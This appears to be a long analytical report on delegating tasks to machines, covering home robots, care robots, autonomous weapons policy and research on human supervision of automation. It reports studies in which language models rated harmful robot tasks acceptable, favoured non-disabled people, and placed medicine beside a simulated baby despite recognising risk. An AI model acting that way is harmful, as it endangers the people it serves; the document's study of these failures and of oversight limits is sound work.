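Humanoid robots are supposed to take on an open-ended range of chores. The best-known one on sale is 1X's NEO, which costs early buyers $20,000. 1X advertises it as a housekeeper that folds laundry, organises shelves and tidies rooms, but on its product page, *NEO Home Robot*, the company promises early owners only "basic autonomy". According to The Robot Report, the functions promised from the first day include opening the door to guests, fetching things and turning off the lights.

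For chores NEO doesn't know, the owner can book a session with a 1X "Expert", who guides the robot remotely. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that the company had not specified which functions would work without such help at launch. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a review in *MIT Technology Review* that found NEO still needs an operator for most tasks. Demonstrations can also make NEO look more autonomous than it is. 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, reports, citing a *Wired* interview, that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a July video of NEO's new hands.

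The best evidence of what a humanoid can do alone comes from a rival company, Figure, which tested its robot in 30 unfamiliar homes around San Francisco. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robot completed 56% of trials of tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. A version without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour completed 9%.

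The scoring was strict. The robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. A robot that leaves one toy on the floor is still quite useful, so 56% may understate its value. But Figure had already trained the robot on these three chores elsewhere, as the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技 explains in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. The trials tested the robot in new rooms with new objects, and none of the chores involved working around a dog or a child.

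Progress on other household tasks is also quick but uneven. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a team's entry in a competition for simulated household robots. On ten tasks that the team reviewed in both 2025 and 2026, the rate of full success rose from 20% to 36%. Falls became less common, but the robot still often couldn't pick things up or put them down accurately.

### The person inside the robot

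When a 1X employee folds the laundry by remotely controlling the NEO robot, the householder has delegated the job to a stranger rather than a machine. NEO's autonomy is hard to judge from the finished chores because its operator, unlike Waymo's remote agents, may be doing much of the work. A buyer would learn more from how many hours the robot works per hour of human help than from a list of chores.

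An article in The Robot Report argues that 1X should embrace this and sell NEO as a way for people to do housework remotely, which would at least be candid. Families have long let cleaners into their homes, but they usually meet the cleaner first, and the cleaner doesn't film the visit.

1X has taken the privacy problem seriously. According to *1X's NEO home robot launches*, the company's operators work in the United States and can connect only if the user consents to each session. The rings on NEO's ears change colour while an operator is connected, and the owner can end the session at any time. NEO can also blur people's faces and stay out of rooms that the owner has marked as off limits.

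These are good protections for the owner, but they do less for a babysitter who doesn't know what the coloured rings mean. Blurring faces also doesn't hide the letters on the kitchen table. Buyers have to consent to more than individual remote sessions. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions* reports that early customers must agree to data collection in the home to train the system. A guest could ask the owner to end a remote session, but would find it much harder to get a recording removed from a training set.

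### Will a robot refuse a harmful instruction?

A household robot that accepts requests in ordinary language will sometimes receive a dangerous one, through malice or by mistake. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) described 31 harmful tasks to four chatbots available in December 2023 and asked whether a robot under the chatbot's control should accept each task.

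HuggingChat, running Llama 2, rated ten of the tasks acceptable. ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 accepted eight, Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one. All four accepted an instruction to take away people's mobility aids, which could leave a wheelchair user stranded. The wording of a task greatly affected the ratings. Every chatbot rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

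The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 and a small model, Mistral 7B, for discrimination. When a robot needed help cooking dinner, GPT-3.5 nearly always favored asking a non-disabled person over a disabled one, whatever the disability.

The study appeared in a journal in November 2025, and King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) presents it as showing that popular models are unsafe for general-purpose robots. That is a fair conclusion about the four models tested, but no robot moved in the safety test, where the models filled in a table once for each version of the question. Azeem and colleagues also counted rating a harmful task "feasible" as a failure. That seems too harsh, because stealing a credit card is feasible, and rating it that way isn't agreeing to do it.

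In a newer test, *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had models control a simulated robot arm in 91 household scenes where carrying out the instruction would cause harm. In one, the instruction is "close the microwave" and a cat is in the way of the door. The researchers first asked each model whether the instruction was risky, then gave it control of the arm. The table shows results for five of the twelve models.

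| Model | Judged the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger | Failed for another reason | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 2% | 26% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 4% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 4% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 24% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93% | 3% | 94% | 3% |

The models could mostly recognize the danger but often didn't use that knowledge while acting. In about half of the harmful runs, neither the victim nor the hazard appeared in the model's notes. Qwen's harm rate was low because it could rarely do the task at all.

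The models did worst on poisoning. When asked to put a medicine bottle within a baby's reach, for example, they refused only 7% of the time and caused harm in 61% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes took care not to touch the baby but overlooked the risk of poisoning and placed the medicine next to the baby.

"Harm" here means that simulated objects ended up in a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. The models' instructions also didn't mention safety, and the models used a low reasoning setting. A careful manufacturer would change both, but asking the models to write out some reasoning first hardly helped. Telling them that the people and animals were living beings reduced harm from 37% to 30% on average, which is still far too high for a kitchen.

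Some robots use a different kind of model, which learns from demonstrations to turn camera images and a command directly into movement. Chang and colleagues found that these models almost never refuse a command, and that they caused little harm only because they were bad at the tasks. When the researchers trained one further on harmless demonstrations, its harm rate rose from 19% to 35%. Making such a robot better at housework can therefore make it more dangerous, unless someone also teaches it when to stop.

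There is little evidence of how often any of this happens in real homes. US regulators collect reports of driverless car crashes, but *Failing Gracefully* (2026) reports that real-world data on the consequences of service robot failures are scarce.

### Robots that care for older people

Care robots raise the same safety problems, along with worries about what it is like to live with one. In *Granny and the robots* (2012), Amanda and Noel Sharkey feared that older people would lose human contact if robots took over tasks that carers or relatives now visit to do. They also worried about constant monitoring, about robots that restrict people's actions for their own good, and about deception, since someone with dementia may believe that a robot pet cares about them. But they thought that careful use could make older people less dependent and give them more opportunities to meet others.

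Paro, a robotic baby seal that moves and makes sounds when stroked, is among the best-studied examples. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, Moyle and colleagues (2017) report a trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. Some received Paro for 15 minutes three times a week, some received a Paro with its robotic features off, and the rest had their usual care. In video recordings, people given the working robot showed more pleasure and less agitation than those given usual care, but its only advantage over the switched-off seal was that people looked at it and talked to it more. On a standard questionnaire, agitation did not differ between the three groups.

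This makes the deception harder to justify, because a soft toy provides much of the benefit without simulating a response. The extra engagement could still be worthwhile for someone who hardly speaks to anyone. The trial can't settle the worry about lost human contact, which depends on whether managers and families treat time with the seal as a substitute for time with them.

Claims about companion robots at home need similar care. New York State's Office for the Aging announced in 2023 that ElliQ, a talking tabletop device, had reduced loneliness among its users by 95%. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the reduction the device caused.

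Care robots do not necessarily save work either. Azeem and colleagues cite research by James Wright, who found that robots meant to reduce the workload in elder care increased it. At the Japanese care home Wright studied, staff soon stopped using a lifting robot because wheeling it from room to room took time they could have spent with residents.

Older people's preferences about robot help at home depend on the task. In *Older Adults' Preferences for and Acceptance of Robot Assistance for Everyday Living Tasks*, Smarr and colleagues (2012) questioned 21 people with an average age of 80. The participants preferred a robot to a person for housework, laundry and reminders to take medicine, but were less open to a robot that would shave them or do their hair. The sample was small, and none of them had lived with such a robot. Still, the answers suggest that some people would rather depend on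 a machine for chores than keep asking their children.

### When a relative buys the robot

Misselhorn asks how long a care system should wait before telling relatives that someone hasn't moved. Suppose a woman buys a robot for her father, who lives alone, and sets it to alert her after an hour without movement. He likes a two-hour nap and doesn't want her to know when he sleeps. He delegates the housework to the robot, but he also has to live with the monitoring that she, as its owner, has delegated to it.

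If the man living with the robot can make his own decisions, he should decide what it reports about him, even if the woman who bought it thinks he is taking a foolish risk. Paying for the robot gives her no more right to watch him than paying for his telephone would give her to listen to his calls. If he has dementia and can't decide, someone else may have legal authority to decide for him, and that person isn't necessarily the buyer.

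An app with a single owner's account gives the daughter control by default, so she could approve a remote session from her office that lets a stranger look around her father's bedroom. A better design would require consent from the person in the room and give that person an off switch that the daughter can't override from her phone.

### Which safety rules apply?

The main international standard is ISO 13482, published in 2014 for personal care robots. It covers robots that fetch and carry objects, help people move, or transport people. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards such as collisions, batteries and wrong autonomous decisions, and to consider pets and property where appropriate. ISO has since drafted a revision that extends the standard to service robots in general. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but following it helps a company show that it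 took reasonable care.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, machines that operate with some autonomy and change their own behaviour must communicate what they are going to do in a way people can understand. If a machine relies on self-evolving, machine-learned software for a safety function, such as stopping when a person is close, an independent body must assess it before sale. The wording leaves unclear whether this rule covers software that learned in the factory and no longer changes.

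The regulation also excludes household appliances that the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment already cover. A robot vacuum is clearly an appliance, but lawyers could disagree about whether a humanoid robot that vacuums, answers the door and carries a tray to someone in bed is one.

Even where the regulation applies, its independent check covers only software that performs a safety function. A manufacturer could submit the system that stops the robot's arm for assessment and argue that the model that chooses the chores performs no such function. The robot could then pass the check even if it would place a medicine bottle beside a baby.

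## What may a weapon system decide?

Unlike a household robot, a weapon is meant to injure people or destroy things. To make it safe, its designers have to ensure that it harms only what the people in charge have lawfully decided to attack. That decision has several parts, and armed forces delegated some of them to machines long ago.

### The steps of an attack

Military writers call the sequence from finding a target to hitting it the kill chain.

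| Step | What someone or something has to decide | How far machines do it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Where to look, and what is worth reporting | Software searches radar signals and aerial images |
| Identifying | What the object is, and whether the law allows an attack on it | Software can often recognise a tank, but what a building is used for is much harder to establish |
| Selecting | Which of the possible targets to attack | Software ranks targets for people, and some weapons choose for themselves |
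| Approving | Whether to go ahead, given the likely harm to civilians | Usually a person does this, but some air defences can fire without waiting for one |
| Striking | How to reach the target | Homing missiles have steered themselves for decades |
| Assessing | What the attack hit, and whether to attack again | Software can compare images from before and after |

Hardly anyone objects when a missile steers itself towards an aircraft that a pilot has chosen. People argue mostly about selecting targets and approving attacks. Identifying targets probably deserves more attention than it gets. A camera may be able to show that an object is a lorry, but not whether the lorry is a lawful target, because that depends on what it carries and for whom. An officer who approves an attack usually relies on someone else's identification of the target, and if it is wrong, even a careful officer can approve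 the killing of civilians.

### How the Pentagon classifies weapons

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive classes a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. Gubrud (2015) found this definition helpful because it avoids arguments about free will and Kantian autonomy.

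| Category | Who selects the target | Extra review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks an individual target or a specific group | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can step in and stop it | Yes, with exceptions for defending bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as missiles |
| Autonomous without such supervision | The weapon | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal force, without projectiles or explosives, against equipment |

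A "specific target group" is something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not a whole class such as every tank of a certain model. A drone that may attack only the formation its operator picked out is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that may attack any enemy tank it finds is autonomous.

The distinction is harder to apply once the tanks move. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent after a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the operator's choice still allows the drones to hunt for the tanks one by one.

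The categories also mix what a weapon can do with what people intend it to do. A weapon is autonomous if it can select targets, but semi-autonomous if its users intend it to attack only targets an operator has selected. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drone can carry out an entire mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether it attacked. The drone could therefore change category if its orders changed.

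This matters because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. Gubrud objected that these include weapons meant to kill people. For other weapons, three senior officials must approve formal development before it begins, and three must approve the weapon before it enters service. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request more input. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

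The review may have had little effect so far. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required it. As Lawfare explains, the directive only determines which weapons need extra scrutiny and does not ban any, contrary to a common belief.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version specifies what level is appropriate, as Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association have complained. The standard does not require constant control. A commander who never sees what a weapon hits still exercises some judgement over the use of force by deciding where and when to release it.

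American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the directive's wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable up to a point, since a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile can't deliberate like a planning staff with a week to choose which bridge to attack. But the defence would be more convincing if the directive gave even one example of too little judgement.

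The directive's wording may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September.

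### What the Red Cross and other states want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which works to develop the laws of war, wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and any that target human beings directly. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons by type of target, duration, area and scale, allow them only where no civilians are present, and require that people can supervise them and switch them off.

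Suppose an army wants a drone that searches a valley for enemy soldiers and attacks them without further human input. The Red Cross would prohibit it no matter how accurate it was. American policy would class it as autonomous because "enemy soldiers" is not a specific group, but senior officials could approve it.

China's 2018 position paper defined the weapons of concern so narrowly that the drone would probably fall outside the definition. Among other features, such a weapon had to be impossible to stop once started, so an off switch would exclude it. Russia has long argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a *Guardian* report, lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the main advocates of a binding treaty in 2026.

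Soldiers and inspectors can understand the Red Cross's ban on targeting people, but its rule about civilians is harder to apply. A city's automatic missile defence works above thousands of civilians, so a strict reading of the rule could forbid a use of autonomy that most people would want.

### Software that recommends targets

A person can approve every attack and still depend on software for nearly everything they know about the target. Directive 3000.09 may not cover such software, because it does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Just Security says it is unclear how to classify AI that proposes plans to commanders, and reports that in the war in Iran, AI already advised on steps before and after a weapon was fired.

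The best-known example is Maven, a project the Pentagon began in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone footage. The data company Palantir now supplies a much broader system for choosing targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

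That is one target every 86 seconds, but each may have received more than 86 seconds of thought, because many people work in parallel and staff may have prepared targets weeks before. Checking each of 1,000 targets for half an hour would take 500 hours, which 63 people could do in one eight-hour shift each. To judge whether human approval was a real check, one would need to know how long reviewers spent on each target and how often they rejected one.

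One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not released official findings by 26 November.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

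These statements settle little. Palantir's is hard to assess because the Pentagon has not released its findings. Amodei's point about the final decision concerns who approves an attack, but the reports about Minab are mostly about what that person had been told. If a record still listed the school as a military site, the mistake happened when the target was identified. A human reviewer could have caught it only by checking a newer or independent source, such as a recent photograph. The physicians who reviewed Doctronic's renewals had a similar problem, because they judged each case on the information the software had gathered.

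Software that recommends targets leaves people a chance to refuse, unlike a weapon that selects its own targets. But one recommendation system can influence a thousand attacks in a day, while a single drone may make one. A rule that covers only weapons that select their own targets would therefore miss many delegated decisions.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Militaries delegated firing decisions to machines long before Maven. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at those it classes as threats. In automatic mode, it can fire unless an operator stops it.

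On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both men on board. The system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, apparently heading for the battery. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

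The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. It also found that the battery had limited contact with other units that might have corrected the mistake. The crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's 2012 directive, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The system was tracking a false signal that looked like a ballistic missile. A commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

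The people who fired at the Tornado had therefore accepted a machine's classification, whereas nobody had decided to fire at White. Requiring human approval might have saved White, but would not by itself have saved the Tornado's crew.

A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot systems were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This design suited heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, about a third of its alarms would have been false. The task force recommended more operator involvement, with changes to the software, displays and training.

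The Patriots did well against the nine missiles, and slower approval might have led to deaths on the ground. That success is probably why Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defences of this kind from senior review, provided that they select only equipment ("materiel") as targets. But equipment can have people inside, as the Tornado did with its crew of two, and these defences are one of the few kinds of autonomous weapon known to have killed the wrong people.

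### Reasons to delegate

Speed is the best reason for automatic missile defence. If nobody can approve a shot in time, requiring approval means letting the missile through. The argument is much weaker for attacks that military staff plan in advance, because spending ten more minutes checking a building usually risks only a missed opportunity.

A related argument is that a drone can't get human approval for an attack once jamming has cut its radio link. Just Security describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that according to Ukrainian intelligence operates without a link and can reportedly choose and attack targets by itself. An army that rejects such weapons may have to give up attacks that its enemy can still make. It can still make some of them with semi-autonomous weapons, if someone has found the target and an operator has selected it before the link fails.

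The White House memorandum also argues that AI can make operations precise and reduce harm to civilians. Ronald Arkin, who designed the "ethical governor" for armed robots, has argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, partly because they do not act from fear or anger. If he turns out to be right, more civilians would die if militaries refused to use such robots, which is a serious reason not to ban them forever.

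Precision can mean hitting the chosen target or choosing the right one, and better guidance improves only the first. A missile can land within a metre of where it was aimed and still hit the wrong building. Attacks may also become more frequent as they become cheaper and more accurate. If software halved the civilian deaths per strike and commanders tripled the number of strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Outside researchers can test Waymo's safety claims against its crash reports, but armies don't publish comparable error rates for targeting software.

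Machines can also take risks in place of soldiers, for example by clearing a mined road. Governments owe their soldiers this protection where they can provide it. But much of this protection comes from keeping soldiers away from danger, which a remotely controlled machine also does. Letting the machine select targets adds protection mainly when communication links fail or there are too few operators.

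### Reasons to keep the decision

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take precautions. They also forbid attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. According to the ICRC, a UN expert group agreed in 2023 that control over autonomous weapons is needed to comply with these rules. These rules are hard for machines to apply because they often depend on people's intentions, such as whether a soldier who is still carrying a rifle is trying to surrender.

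Defenders of autonomy reply that the law binds commanders, who can make these judgements before they release a weapon. They are right when conditions are stable. A commander who sends a weapon against warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea for half an hour can foresee fairly well what it will meet. The same commander could not predict much about a town six hours later, when families might have moved into an abandoned barracks. This difference is a good argument for the Red Cross's limits on time and place, but by itself it doesn't support a ban on all autonomous weapons.

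According to the dignity argument, a person should not die because a machine matched them to a pattern when no human has considered whether to kill them. This argument would support a ban on some weapons even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers. In a joint appeal, the UN and the Red Cross called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that should not be crossed (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

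In ordinary war, though, soldiers seldom give the people they attack such consideration. Gunners shelling a trench don't think about each person in it. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has also questioned whether having a pilot in the aircraft above makes any difference to the people under attack. Many civilians would presumably prefer a smaller chance of death to knowing that a human had thought about them.

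One claim that seems to survive is about the people doing the killing. The gunners or their officers decided to attack that trench knowing there were people in it, and someone could ask them why. Nobody made a comparable decision about the soldiers the drone found in the valley. That is a moral loss, and it supports the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that target people better than it supports limits on missile interceptors. It is much harder to say whether this loss would outweigh a large reduction in civilian deaths, though nobody has yet shown that autonomous weapons would bring one. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has raised the separate objection that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what such a weapon does.

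Critics also worry about escalation, because two automatic systems might respond to each other's mistakes faster than officers could intervene. According to the 2023 appeal, governments may also start conflicts more readily if they expect fewer casualties. No war is known to have begun through automatic exchanges of fire, so the size of the escalation risk is largely guesswork.

The best evidence on the other side concerns uncrewed machines in general. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have gone ahead if there had been a crew aboard. But people were piloting that drone remotely, and the president had time to change his mind about the strike. The case therefore supports taking crews out of aircraft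 but, if anything, keeping people in charge of retaliation.

### What the states agreed in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the general laws of war apply to them. States have discussed a specific agreement for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, through which they banned blinding lasers in 1995. The convention has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus, so a single state can block one.

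A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

Most states had wanted a legally binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference, and the *Guardian* put the number above 100. The seven states leading the push wanted a binding treaty negotiated within a year, while the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Bot Mutiny, following the *Guardian*, attributes the conference's failure to Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference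 falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (AFP, The New Indian Express, 2026) presents the outcome as a step towards a pact, whereas the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both descriptions are fair, because the states have agreed for the first time to write a text, but any of them can still block a prohibition it dislikes.

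The states that want a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as others did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind some of the countries best able to build them, but it might still make the weapons harder to sell and to justify publicly.

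### Can a supplier set limits?

Companies that supply AI could also restrict what armies delegate. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The limit Anthropic wanted on autonomous weapons was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which requires such weapons to be reviewed but does not ban them.

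The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

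The June memorandum makes it harder for any supplier to obtain similar limits. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

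The government has a good argument that elected officials, not company executives, should decide how a country fights, and a commander can't rely on software that a supplier might switch off during a battle. But a supplier can agree never to interfere with a running system and still decline to sell it for a particular use. The supplier may also know better than the buyer where its model is unreliable. If the Pentagon wants to decide alone how the model is used, it needs another way to learn about those weaknesses before it delegates a targeting decision to the model.

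## Can people supervise the agents they delegate to?

Uber counted on an operator to watch the road in Tempe, Patriot crews could stop a launch, and physicians check Doctronic's renewals, though eventually only a sample of them. These safeguards all depend on a person noticing the machine's mistake in time and knowing how to correct it. For decades, psychologists have tested whether people can do this, mostly in control rooms, cockpits and simulations of them, and have found that people often fail.

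### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers often automate a job because they think the human operator is unreliable. As Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation*, they then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. These usually include rare emergencies, which the operator now faces with less practice because the machine does the routine work.

Suppose a computer controls the temperature of a chemical tank, and a valve sticks, so an operator has to take over. Someone who controlled the tank by hand every day would make a few small adjustments, and the temperature would settle. An inexperienced operator tends to overcorrect, so the temperature swings above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent a year watching a screen may now perform like a beginner. They will also struggle to tell whether the swings come from the fault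 or from their own handling.

The operator needs up-to-date knowledge of the plant as well as skill. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from a computer within a minute can't do that.

Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

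Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot corrected for a failing engine for as long as it could. The pilots had not noticed the problem, and the jet fell thousands of feet before they regained control.

A company may install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this checking an impossible task. If the program weighs forty measurements in a second, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

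### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the program failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to people passively receiving answers instead of working them out.

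Kaber and Endsley then compared ten levels of automation in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving across a screen before they reached the centre. In some trials, the computer handed back full control three times, for a minute each, at moments the students couldn't predict. In others, the researchers froze the screen and asked the students what was happening. Students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. But when the automation failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

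In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (2015), Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory report a similar result from a simulated chemical plant. More automation improved performance when everything worked, but led to lower awareness and worse performance when something broke. They had hoped to avoid this trade-off by letting operators choose which of four tasks to automate. In normal running, this worked better than having the computer propose actions for the operator to choose from. But it gave no advantage in awareness or in dealing with faults, so being free to take a task back evidently doesn't ensure that people know when they should.

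A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if a measure always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no trend.

| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
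| Performance after a person has to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. The others varied widely between experiments, and in two experiments awareness rose with automation. Rank correlations show only how consistent a trend is, so a designer cannot use the table to estimate how much worse a person will do after a failure.

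Students took part in nearly all of the experiments, which is one reason to doubt, as Jamieson and Skraaning do, whether such results apply to complex professional work.

### Where the damage begins

Onnasch and colleagues suggest that the harm becomes much more likely when a machine goes from analysing a situation to choosing a response. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* illustrates the difference with alarms. A basic alarm signals only that something is wrong, a better one identifies the problem, and a still more automated one also recommends what to do.

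An operator who learns that tank 3 is overheating still has to decide whether to cool it or cut off its supply, which requires thinking about the rest of the plant. If the program also recommends opening valve B, the operator can open it without thinking about anything else. People probably stay aware of the situation because they have to make the choice themselves.

In the six experiments that compared automation on both sides of this line, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68. The correlation with performance after a takeover was −0.90, though only two of the six experiments measured takeovers. The idea is plausible and useful to designers, but it needs more testing.

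### Complacency, automation bias and loss of skill

A supervisor can miss a machine's mistake because they don't look, because they look but trust the machine's output, or because they can no longer do the job. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

Complacency is the failure to monitor a machine closely enough because it usually works. When the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* lost its satellite signal, its navigation system began estimating its position from speed and heading. According to Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, the crew followed the electronic chart for over 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. They missed the error despite lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water, partly because the display kept showing the ship on course. In studies of drivers, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*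 (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on how much more people look away from the road when a car partly drives itself.

Even people who are paying attention can defer too readily to a machine's output. This automation bias may have affected the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado. People can also fail to act because the machine has not alerted them. To avoid either mistake, supervisors need some evidence that doesn't come from the machine, as well as better attention.

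Loss of skill takes longer to appear, and it can happen while the machine is working correctly. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5.

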